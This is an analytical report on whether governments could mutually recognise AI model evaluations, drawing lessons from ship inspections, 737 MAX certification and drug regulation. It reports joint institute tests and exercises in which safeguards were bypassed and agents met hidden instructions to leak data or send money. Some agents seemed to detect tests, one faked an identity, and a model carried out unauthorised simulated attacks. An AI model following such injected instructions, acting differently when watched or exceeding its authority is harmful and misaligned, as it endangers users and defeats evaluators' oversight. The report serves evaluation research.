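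Officials on both sides told the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, that this saves time and staff. GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (2022) compared the two processes but could not determine whether one produced safer aircraft. Flying was already very safe, with about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide in the five years before the review of the 737 MAX. Nobody has worked out how much of this safety is due to shared certification.

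EASA came to rely on the FAA more over time. Its director at the time, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the agreement had gradually reduced EASA's involvement in projects the FAA had approved, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). The FAA in turn relied on Boeing, allowing some of the company's employees to approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf. This arrangement is common in aviation because manufacturers employ so many of the experts.

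The 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Boeing classified an unintended activation as less than hazardous, which allowed it to do a less rigorous safety analysis. Boeing then made MCAS considerably more aggressive during development without updating all the certification documents.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. EASA concentrated on the new features that others had pointed out to it, such as the engines and cockpit displays. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says MCAS was "not adequately highlighted" to the agency as either new or critical. Canadian officials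 looked into MCAS but did not learn everything it could do, one of them told parliament (transcript on openparliament.ca).

The FAA and EASA both approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS, part of the flight-control software, to push the nose down repeatedly.

Several authorities had examined the aircraft, but they all relied on what Boeing had disclosed, so their mistakes were not independent. Three AI institutes would have the same problem if they tested a model using the developer's description of what was new about it.

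The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had too few specialists on the project, that some of them had limited experience of key technical matters, and that there were signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the checks. It did not conclude that delegation is unsafe in itself, and the same arrangement might have worked with enough oversight.

EASA had kept the power to act alone, which proved valuable after the second crash. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and EASA did so on 12 March, a day before the FAA. EASA then ran its own flight and simulator tests, and says about 20 of its experts spent some 20 months on the review. The review also found a wiring problem that could have moved the aircraft's tail controls without a command, a fault the original certification should have ruled out. EASA let the aircraft return to service in January 2021, about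 two months after the FAA did.

Certification has since become slower. The FAA approved the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026, after what it called "almost a decade of extensive review" (FAA, 2026). Legislation that followed the crashes had prolonged the process considerably, according to Digital Journal's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026). The FAA certified the larger MAX 10 in October (Haynes, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification*). Canada still had not approved the MAX 10 in early December but expected to do so within weeks (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026, *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10*).

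The authorities have kept both delegation and their agreement, and have mainly changed how much each checks for itself. In July 2026, after an eight-month safety review, the FAA again allowed Boeing to issue airworthiness certificates for newly built 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). Ky said in an interview that he still thought the agreement provided a very good framework (Aviation Week, *Ky*).

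### Inspecting medicine factories

A factory that makes tablets for both the American and European markets used to receive inspectors from both. The US and the EU agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections, but they never fully implemented the agreement. A revised version took effect in November 2017.

To prepare for the second attempt, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent staff from 2014 to watch audits of the inspectorates in all 28 countries that were then EU members. According to *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019), it also needed each country to protect confidential information and have adequate rules on conflicts of interest. The FDA recognised countries as they passed. France and Italy were recognised at the start, Germany in June 2019 and Slovakia that July.

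Each side can still inspect a factory in the other's territory whenever it wants. The agreement does not yet cover human vaccines or medicines made from blood plasma, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). Since October 2025, European authorities have also been able to rely on FDA inspections in other countries, case by case.

By December 2019 the FDA had deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reading its partners' reports. Routine inspections there fell by 25 per cent, according to the FDA's annual report for that year, quoted in the trade article *MRA*. US and EU inspectors were already focusing more on China and India, according to Citeline's *Inspection Data Reveals US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement's Impact On China and India*. This is a sensible use of the time saved, but these figures measure workload rather than patient safety.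 A committee of the US National Academies looked at similar agreements around the world and found surprisingly little data on how well they worked.

The main failure was delay. About 21 years passed between the first agreement and the recognition of the last inspectorate for human medicines, even though both sides already had experienced inspectors and strong laws.

### Reviewing cancer drugs together

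Drug companies tend to apply for approval in the largest markets first. The median delay between a drug's first application anywhere and its local application was zero in the United States and less than a month in the EU, but 7.9 months in Canada and 18.5 months in Australia, according to research reported by RAPS. Patients in smaller countries may therefore wait a long time for a drug even if their own regulator works quickly.

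The FDA started Project Orbis in 2019 to shorten this wait for promising cancer drugs. A company applies to several regulators at about the same time. The regulators share their assessments and discuss doubts during the review, but each makes its own decision. In the first review, the United States, Canada and Australia all approved a combination treatment for endometrial cancer on 17 September 2019, according to *Regulatory Reform Outcomes and Accelerated Regulatory Pathways for New Prescription Medicines*. In its first year the project received 60 applications, which led to 38 approvals.

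The effect on timing varied a good deal between countries. The table uses figures from *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment*, which compares Orbis drugs with other cancer drugs.

| Regulator | Reduction in the delay between the US application and the local one | Change in local review time |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 395 days | 23 days longer |
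| Switzerland | 233 days | 120 days shorter |
| Canada | 165 days | 77 days shorter |
| Brazil | 90 days | 50 days longer |
| Israel | 75 days | 2 days longer |
| Singapore | 39 days | 94 days shorter |

In most of these countries, the larger gain came from companies applying sooner. Australia's reviews took slightly longer, but its patients still benefited because the applications arrived more than a year earlier. Co-operation may not explain all of the difference, because the FDA selects the drugs for Orbis, and companies and regulators tend to hurry with promising drugs anyway.

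A country can join Orbis and still be left out of a particular application because, according to Smart & Biggar, companies can decide how many regulators to include. Even when a drug is approved through Orbis, patients may not get it. Britain's cost-effectiveness agency considered 15 drug approvals that had gone through Orbis and recommended only six for use in the health service.

### Which conditions exist for AI

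Four conditions seem to have helped these schemes: a legal power to refuse entry, agreed standards, trusted inspectors and shared data. Three industries are too few to prove that all four are necessary, but the schemes' failures often involved a gap in one of them.

| Condition | Shipping | Aviation | Medicines | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse entry | Ports can detain and ban ships | Each authority can ground an aircraft | Each regulator can reject a drug | The EU can have a model withdrawn; the British and American institutes cannot |
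| Agreed standards | International treaties | Similar rules, with known differences | Equivalent inspection standards | No common passing score |
| Trusted inspectors | Joint training | Long co-operation, which the MAX damaged | The FDA assessed each EU inspectorate | Few specialists, and no formal mutual assessment |
| Shared data | A database of inspections | Certification documents, which depend on the manufacturer | Confidential inspection reports and drug assessments | No common database; the Paris Call proposes a repository |

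The power to refuse entry is the most important of these for jurisdiction shopping. The EU does not need American permission to evaluate a model on sale in Europe, just as European ports did not need Panama's permission to inspect Panamanian ships. However, refusing a model would hurt Europe more than refusing a ship. If a port turns away an unsafe ship, another can carry the cargo, but there are only a few frontier developers, and European customers might have no good substitute for a banned model.

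This power also gives companies a reason to co-operate. They join Project Orbis because they need approval and want it sooner. An AI developer does not need approval to release a model in Britain or the United States, so a joint review cannot offer it faster approval.

Experience in aviation suggests that even detailed common standards can miss a danger. Boeing had the 737 MAX certified as a modified version of an aircraft dating from 1967. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the rules for modified aircraft worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effect. An AI developer that releases frequent small updates could create the same problem if evaluators test only what has changed since the last version. A common standard for AI would therefore need to specify how much a model can change before it needs a complete new test.

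AI institutes could build trust as the FDA did, by watching one another work. They could begin without a new law, but they would first have to agree on how to handle companies' secrets. Judging by the medicines agreement, the process could take years, although three AI institutes would have far fewer assessments to make than the FDA's 28.

Shared data would be useful for AI, but it could not support a ranking as reliable as the one for ships. GovAI's count of model releases works out at roughly 35 per company over three years. Under the Paris formula, a company with 35 inspections would go on the black list only after six detentions. Waiting for six failures may be tolerable when the fault is a fire door, but one release of a sufficiently dangerous model could be a disaster. AI institutes would gain more from sharing the details of each failure than from calculating failure rates.

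The European Commission has the right to see a model's weights and source code, so it need not rely on what the developer chooses to highlight. EASA relied on the manufacturer in this way when it first reviewed the 737 MAX. But the Commission would need enough specialists to examine the weights and code. EASA later assigned about 20 experts to one aircraft, which is more than half the number of people in the Commission's whole enforcement unit when it started.

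## What joint tests of AI models have been done

The American and British AI institutes published the results of two joint tests of unreleased models at the end of 2024. The Network has also run three joint exercises, mostly on open-weight models. The institutes have learned a good deal about testing from this work, but it differs from the shared inspections of ships and medicine factories, in which one authority acts on what another has found.

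### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

According to its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, Anthropic gave both institutes access to an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it on 22 October 2024. OpenAI did the same with o1, which it released on 5 December. The institutes described their access as "limited" but did not publish how many days they had.

Each institute chose and ran its own tasks, then the two compared methods and discussed what the results meant. They gave the developer their first findings before each model's release and published a report four weeks after the release for Sonnet and 13 days after it for o1. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports tests of biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The o1 tests did not cover safeguards, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation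 of OpenAI's o1 Model*. UK AISI published no biology results for either model.

For many tasks, the testers turned the model into an agent by giving it a virtual computer, software tools and a goal. In a typical cyber task, the goal was to break into a machine and find a hidden string of text. Each model had ten attempts at each cyber task and passed if at least one succeeded. The American testers stopped each attempt after 100 messages.

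The table compares each model with the best-scoring older model on the same test. UK AISI counts a task as "apprentice level" if it requires the skills of someone with one to three years of professional experience.

| Test | Institute | Sonnet | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
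| Improving machine-learning models | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In cybersecurity, both institutes found Sonnet close to the best existing models. Both also bypassed its safeguards, as other researchers had done with other models. In biology, the American institute found Sonnet well below human experts on most questions, but it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could use specialist software.

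UK AISI's staff then helped Sonnet with some tasks it had failed, to find out how much help it needed. In one apprentice-level task, they supplied the right method of attack and an outline of the code, but the model still could not write a working exploit. This suggests that a novice with a few hints could not have used Sonnet to carry out that attack.

In cyber tests, US AISI found o1 ten percentage points ahead of the best older model, while UK AISI found it ten points behind on apprentice-level tasks. The institutes used different tasks: US AISI's all came from public hacking competitions, but UK AISI had written or commissioned 32 of its 47 privately. Only 13 of UK AISI's tasks were at apprentice level, so each was worth nearly eight points. The British score is also uncertain, because the overview of the institutes' full report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) gives 46 per cent, equal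 to the best older model, but the detailed results give 36 per cent.

Sonnet's score on UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks rose from 36 to 46 per cent between the two reports, although the model had not changed. These percentages correspond to five of 14 tasks solved in the first report and six of 13 in the second. On the American challenges, Sonnet's score rose from 32.5 to 35 per cent, which is one more task out of 40.

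The version of o1 that the institutes tested also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. Staff rewrote prompts and added ways for the model to recover from errors, but they warned that a version better suited to tools might perform more strongly. The tested version also lacked some of the safety measures that OpenAI planned for the public one. In their report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) told readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release", and they gave the same warning about o1.

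### Testing the same models after 2024

Both institutes continued to work with the leading developers. In September 2025 OpenAI described some of its work with them, including attempts to break its safeguards against biological misuse and searches for security flaws in its products. This work was closer to finding and fixing faults than to the side-by-side scoring of late 2024.

In 2026 UK AISI and the American centre assessed GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, in separate studies. Joint testing is a small part of the two institutes' work. UK AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and the American centre has completed dozens of its own evaluations.

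### How one model got three different scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same public tests to Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, in the first exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The tests were too easy to reveal much about the model, but the institutes wanted to try out the process, according to the Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

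| Institute | School maths problems | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, then 96.2% after debugging | 77.5% |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7% |

On the maths test, Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one, although both institutes had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The three teams shared their code and the model's answers to find out why. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on how much the model could write. Once they had fixed these differences, the scores nearly matched.

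The reading comprehension scores differed because the American testers chose to ask the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions, while the other two teams used basic ones. The American score is probably a better guide to what a determined user could get from the model, and the British score to what a casual user would get.

Such a difference could determine whether a law applies. Suppose a country required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 per cent on a test of a dangerous skill. With a spread like the one in reading comprehension, the same model would need the safeguards if the American institute tested it but not if the British or Singaporean institute did. A developer that could choose its evaluator would have a reason to pick the one that put the least effort into its prompts.

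The number of attempts allowed can matter as much. o1 solved 45 per cent of the American cyber challenges when one success in ten attempts was enough, but only 34.5 per cent of its individual attempts succeeded. Two institutes could therefore use the same data and publish scores that differ by more than ten percentage points.

### Safeguards in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the Network presented at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages to check whether their safeguards worked as well in Telugu or Kiswahili as in English. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks. A third model evaluated the answers, and speakers of each language then checked its evaluations.

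*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, especially against jailbreaks. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

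The judge model was less reliable than an evaluator would want, disagreeing with the human reviewers on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages and on 18.9 per cent in Japanese. The most common disagreement was over answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information, which the judge accepted because of the warning. In one case, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The tested model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test would need. The judge rated this answer acceptable, but the human reviewer did not.

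Some prompts also depended on national law. Canada's institute assessed the Cantonese answers from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to get the models to infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016. An answer that fails in one country could therefore be acceptable in another, and mutual recognition would not work for this part of a test. The problem is much smaller for cyberattacks or biological weapons, which are dangerous regardless of national law.

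Britain also ran Mistral Large through two sets of cyber tests. One was a French set of 13,000 prompts, each of which the model answered ten times. This time the members agreed on prompts and software before they started. According to the Network's own summary, this made the results quicker to review than in November.

### Agents that leak data or commit fraud

The third exercise tested agents, which can do harm through their actions as well as their answers. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity. The Australian government published an account of the exercise on 17 July 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025), and *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) contains the full results.

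Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. One agent used a large closed model and the other a smaller open-weight model, neither of which was named. In some tasks, the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. In still others, an innocent request contained a trap, such as a password in one of the posts the agent was asked to publish. The agents' tools were simulated, so the tests could not harm anyone.

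The other institutes translated the tasks and tools, and marked the agents' behaviour in their own languages. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. France tried a different model and a different prompt for the judge. Korea varied the models' size and their temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. In its tests, larger models usually did better, and temperature made no significant difference.

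On average across the languages, the large model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks and the small one about 23 per cent. In the second exercise, where models only had to answer questions, the highest pass rate in any category was about 99 per cent. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that safeguards designed for conversation work less well when a model can take actions.

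A pass rate in this exercise also mixes safety with competence. An agent failed if it refused an innocent request, and could fail if it did not manage to use the tools. About 30 per cent of the innocent tasks in English failed at the tool-use stage. Incompetence could also help an agent pass. Canada's testers found both agents harder to attack with hidden instructions in Farsi than in English, probably because the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi. The testers expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved.

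Singapore used two AI models to judge the agents' behaviour. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one model's ratings differed from those of human markers on about 23 per cent of tasks, and the other's on about 28 per cent. In one task, the user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and both models classified the request as innocent. An institute that relied on such models alone would usually have rated the agents as safer than human markers did.

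The agents sometimes appeared to realise that they were in a test. One invented a false identity and used it to apply for an American social security number, then advised the user to treat "such simulations responsibly and ethically". In English alone, the testers noticed at least two such cases for one agent and five for the other. They attributed many of these cases to unrealistic tools. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results may not predict its behaviour after release.

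The results come from a single run, and a difference of two percentage points amounts to only about three tasks. Seah and colleagues therefore put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact scores.

### Agents that hack

For the cybersecurity strand, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models, which they called E and F. They used two public sets of hacking challenges: Cybench, with 40 professional-level tasks, and the easier Intercode, with 79. Institutes from Canada, Kenya and Korea helped analyse the results.

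The testers agreed on a standard set-up of ten attempts per task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and then changed one setting at a time. The choice of challenges had by far the largest effect. In one comparison, Model E succeeded in 67.5 per cent of attempts on Intercode and 10.5 per cent on Cybench. Changing the prompt or removing one tool made little difference overall. The agents could usually find another way to do the task when a tool was missing.

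Model E's score on Intercode fell by about 39 per cent as its temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F was much less affected. Seah and colleagues report this in several parts of their analysis, but in their list of key findings they write that F declined and E did not. UK AISI's online summary has the same reversal. Somebody probably swapped the labels. The mistake is small for a research paper, but a regulator who read only the summary would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both models.

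Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes on Cybench, even though Model E had run out of tokens in about 81 per cent of its failures. Model E often repeated plans that had already failed. Model F was more likely to give up early. Without reading the agents' transcripts, an evaluator could easily have blamed the limit for Model E's failures.

Some failures were the testers' fault. In one task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found possible problems with the test environment in 13 per cent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 per cent of Model F's. The agents could still have solved the tasks in other ways, but their scores probably understate their hacking ability, which is more dangerous than overstating it.

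The models' results also varied widely between attempts. On 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. An institute that allowed one attempt per task could easily judge the model's ability on these tasks differently from one that allowed ten.

### Which governments took part

The United States helped to lead the first exercise but had almost disappeared by the third.

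| Exercise | Leaders | American role |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024: public tests of one model | US, UK, Singapore | Joint leader, and ran tests |
| February 2025: safeguards in ten languages, and cyber skills | Singapore, Japan, UK | Helped to analyse the cyber results |
| July 2025: agents | Singapore, UK | None, though the testers used American code |

The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) also does not list the United States among the participants in the second exercise. The United States was the only one of the Network's ten members that took no part in the third, which used a version of Cybench written by the American centre. The Trump administration was changing the centre's name and priorities at about that time, which may explain the country's absence.

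Losing the American institute matters more than losing most other members would, because it has agreements to test unreleased models. The remaining members can still practise on open-weight models, but those are usually some months behind the most advanced models.

The participating institutes did not have equal control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya progressed from marking answers to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. The study's example of the reverse is the EU AI Office, which ran tests designed by others. The office is the one body with legal powers over developers, so it would need to be able to design its own tests before it could rely on them in a case against a company.

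### A new name and shared principles

In December 2025 the Network took its present name, dropping the word "safety" as the British and American institutes had already done. The American centre was still a member and hosted the other members and AI companies in San Diego that month. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, stressed the importance of trust, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. By contrast, the American government wanted technical practices that would promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

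UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the areas of agreement that the members published in February 2026. They agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before designing it, and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat it. Evaluators should also check transcripts for faults, report how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures. Finally, they should decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. The American and British reading scores had differed because of this choice.

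These principles are sensible, and several would have prevented problems in the earlier exercises. The members could agree on them more easily because none obliges a government to do anything. The members did not propose a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

They also left open whether every evaluation should start from a theory of how a model could cause harm, what to test first when money is short, how flexible a standard report should be, and how to test a complete AI system instead of the model alone. Deciding which results to share was also difficult, because a detailed account of a dangerous skill can help someone reproduce it.

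The UK became the Network's co-ordinator for 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members had completed their first best-practice document by the time they met in Seoul in July. The document advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable, getting the best performance out of a model, and finding faults in their own software. The Network planned to write further guidance, particularly on agents.

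Three members also published answers to the open questions. Singapore's institute recommended realistic test environments for complete systems. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, while withholding material that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The French institute advised evaluators with limited resources to start by asking who will use the results, what decision they will inform, and which findings would change that decision.

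### Britain and Canada

On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed an AI partnership first announced in May 2024. The agreement, in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), commits them to regular exchanges about frontier models' capabilities and risks, and how to evaluate them. They will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

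The two governments promised less on joint testing. They are "exploring" staff exchanges and co-ordinated evaluations, but did not name a model or set a date. Staff exchanges could be more valuable at first, because evaluators could watch one another work, as the US drug regulator did in Europe, without waiting for a developer to give both institutes a model.

The governments will also work on compatible standards "to enable recognition" of good security practices. These standards could eventually make it easier for each government to accept the other's tests, but so far the plan covers only companies' practices, not evaluation results.

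### Effects on releases and national tests

There is no public evidence that a joint test has decided whether a company released a model. Anthropic and OpenAI received the institutes' findings in time to act on them and may have done so, but the institutes did not report any resulting changes. The institutes had no power to delay either model and said that their results were not a judgement on whether either was fit for release. In the first two Network exercises, the models tested were already public.

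Joint tests have not replaced national ones either. The American and British institutes each ran a full set of their own tests on Sonnet and o1, so the developers gave access to two evaluators and saved little or no work. The Network's language exercises came closest to a shared test, because Singapore ran the models and the other institutes marked the output instead of repeating the runs. Those institutes relied on a partner's work for research, but none has yet had to do so when deciding whether a company could sell a model in its country.

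## Disputes between governments over access to models

The American and British institutes could run their joint tests in 2024 because Anthropic and OpenAI gave both the same unreleased models. The institutes had agreed that April to share access to models, according to UK AISI. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the same two companies to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. It reportedly dropped the request the following month. Britain still has no legal right to see a model before release, so the same thing could happen again.

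### Why a government may keep a test to itself

A government can want every frontier model tested without wanting its allies to do the testing, because a model with strong cyber skills is a security asset to whoever has it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes its cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model the company had released. Like their predecessors, Mythos 5.1 and the public Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards.

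Suppose the model finds a flaw in software used by a hospital in Ohio and another in Leeds. If American agencies get the model a month early, they can protect the hospital in Ohio straight away. The hospital in Leeds benefits only if the agencies tell the software's maker and the maker sends a fix to all its customers. The agencies may prefer to wait, because a public fix shows attackers where the flaw was. An intelligence service might even want to exploit the flaw. Early access is therefore worth more to a government if fewer others have it.

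Test results can help attackers as well as defenders, and the tests themselves may contain secrets. UK AISI argued in 2024 that state evaluators are especially well placed to use national security information in their tests. A government that shares such a test with a foreign institute reveals some of what it knows about the threat.

The risk of theft is another argument for excluding the British institute, but a fairly weak one. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, said in October that AI companies could not prevent an adversarial country from stealing their models. But evaluators can test a model on the developer's servers without holding its weights, so a thief who wanted the weights would do better to attack the developer.

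The two institutes still worked together when the work did not put American secrets at risk. In July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it was less capable at cyber tasks than the leading American closed models.

### Britain loses early access

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations had access and that it was working with the US government to add partners at home and abroad. The *Financial Times* reported that American organisations similar to UK AISI had received the model. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes fears of a "protectionist"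 trend among American developers. The British government's public response was mild, with the Cabinet Office saying only that the institute continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked for a US review before the UK AI Security Institute's tests. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

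That last claim is hard to reconcile with events three weeks earlier, when UK AISI tested OpenAI's Astra model in the week of its release, just after Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1. Unless American agencies had already finished with Astra, the government was not applying the policy to every model.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision after Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, lobbied it privately. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and *Telegraph* reports. But UK AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 when it launched, 40 days before the reversal became public. Some parts of this account are much better established than others.

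| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Only American organisations had Mythos 5.1 at launch | Anthropic said so in its announcement |
| UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | Press reports; the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access |
| The White House asked companies to hold back new models | Politico's report, which a British official confirmed to Bloomberg |
| The White House caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 | Butcher writes that it did; Anthropic declined to comment to Politico |
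| Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the models they launched on 22 September | Press reports; neither company had confirmed this by 25 September |
| The White House reversed its decision | The *Telegraph*'s report; Trump's representatives did not immediately comment |

The fourth claim is plausible, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before the request became public, and nobody has said exactly when the White House made the request. Butcher also calls it an order, while most other accounts describe a request. The difference may not have mattered much to Anthropic, because the US government had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's models in June and had warned that it could do so again.

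The public launches also limited what Britain lost. Anyone at UK AISI could have used Opus 5.5 as an ordinary customer from 22 September. The institute stood to lose time with the model before the launch and the chance to test a version with weaker safeguards.

Narayan was due to give a speech in London on 12 October, the day after the *Telegraph*'s report. According to advance reports, he would say that AI companies must improve their security and could not be left to regulate themselves. He was also expected to announce stricter requirements for operators of critical infrastructure to report security breaches involving AI. These would not give UK AISI a right of access to any model. Britain had regained its access by lobbying, and would have to lobby again if the White House reversed its decision.

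The reversal also leaves companies to decide whether to give Britain early access to their models. According to the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), developers can now do so without coming into conflict with the administration. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that UK AISI has since tested GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated network, and that both models beat it. The institute can evidently still test OpenAI's newest models, although it may have run those tests after the models were released.

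Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that UK AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted. They suggest that it do more work that doesn't depend on this access, such as helping British testing companies and researching ways to verify developers' claims. This is a sensible precaution against losing access, but ministers could not use this work to find out what an unreleased model can do.

### Who chose the evaluator

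This was probably not jurisdiction shopping. Anthropic could have used a British evaluator as well as American ones, but neither country required a test, so it had no stricter rule to avoid. If the White House's request explains the decision, the company did not choose freely, and a law against developers choosing lenient evaluators would not have helped.

Developers, however, had their own objections to testing by many countries. In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading companies had not given the British institute their models before release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before release a nice idea but very difficult to carry out. Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless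 gave both institutes access to models later that year.

Clegg's complaint was reasonable if every institute wanted its own turn to test a model. METR, a private evaluation group, had ten business days to test Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). If each of the Network's ten members took that long, one after another, a developer would wait 20 weeks. But a developer that wanted to avoid a demanding evaluator could make the same complaint.

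Suppose a serious finding would cost a developer $200 million by delaying a release. One institute has a 30 per cent chance of making such a finding, and another, which tests less thoroughly, has a 10 per cent chance. Choosing the less thorough institute reduces the expected cost from $60 million to $20 million. A developer that worries about lawsuits or a disaster after release might still prefer the more thorough one, because it is more likely to find a problem while there is time to fix it.

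The developer can disadvantage the stricter institute without refusing it access. It can give that institute the model a week before launch and the other one a month before, or supply a version with all its safeguards on. An evaluator that relies on developers' goodwill also has reason to be careful about what it publishes. UK AISI has not been especially cautious. On 28 September, during the dispute, it published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Publishing such findings makes an evaluator more useful to the public but possibly less attractive to developers.

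METR's work on Mythos 5.1 shows how much a developer can control when testing is voluntary. To assess how well the model could do AI research, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview with a staff member. It ran only a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all of this and took no payment, and nothing suggests that Anthropic chose it for being lenient. But a less scrupulous evaluator could accept the same terms without disclosing them.

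Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were building "cosier relationships" with testing bodies. He saw this as part of an attempt to prevent strict American and British rules. Close relationships also help evaluators, since a developer is more likely to share internal documents with people it trusts. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether a developer is helping an evaluator or trying to win it over.

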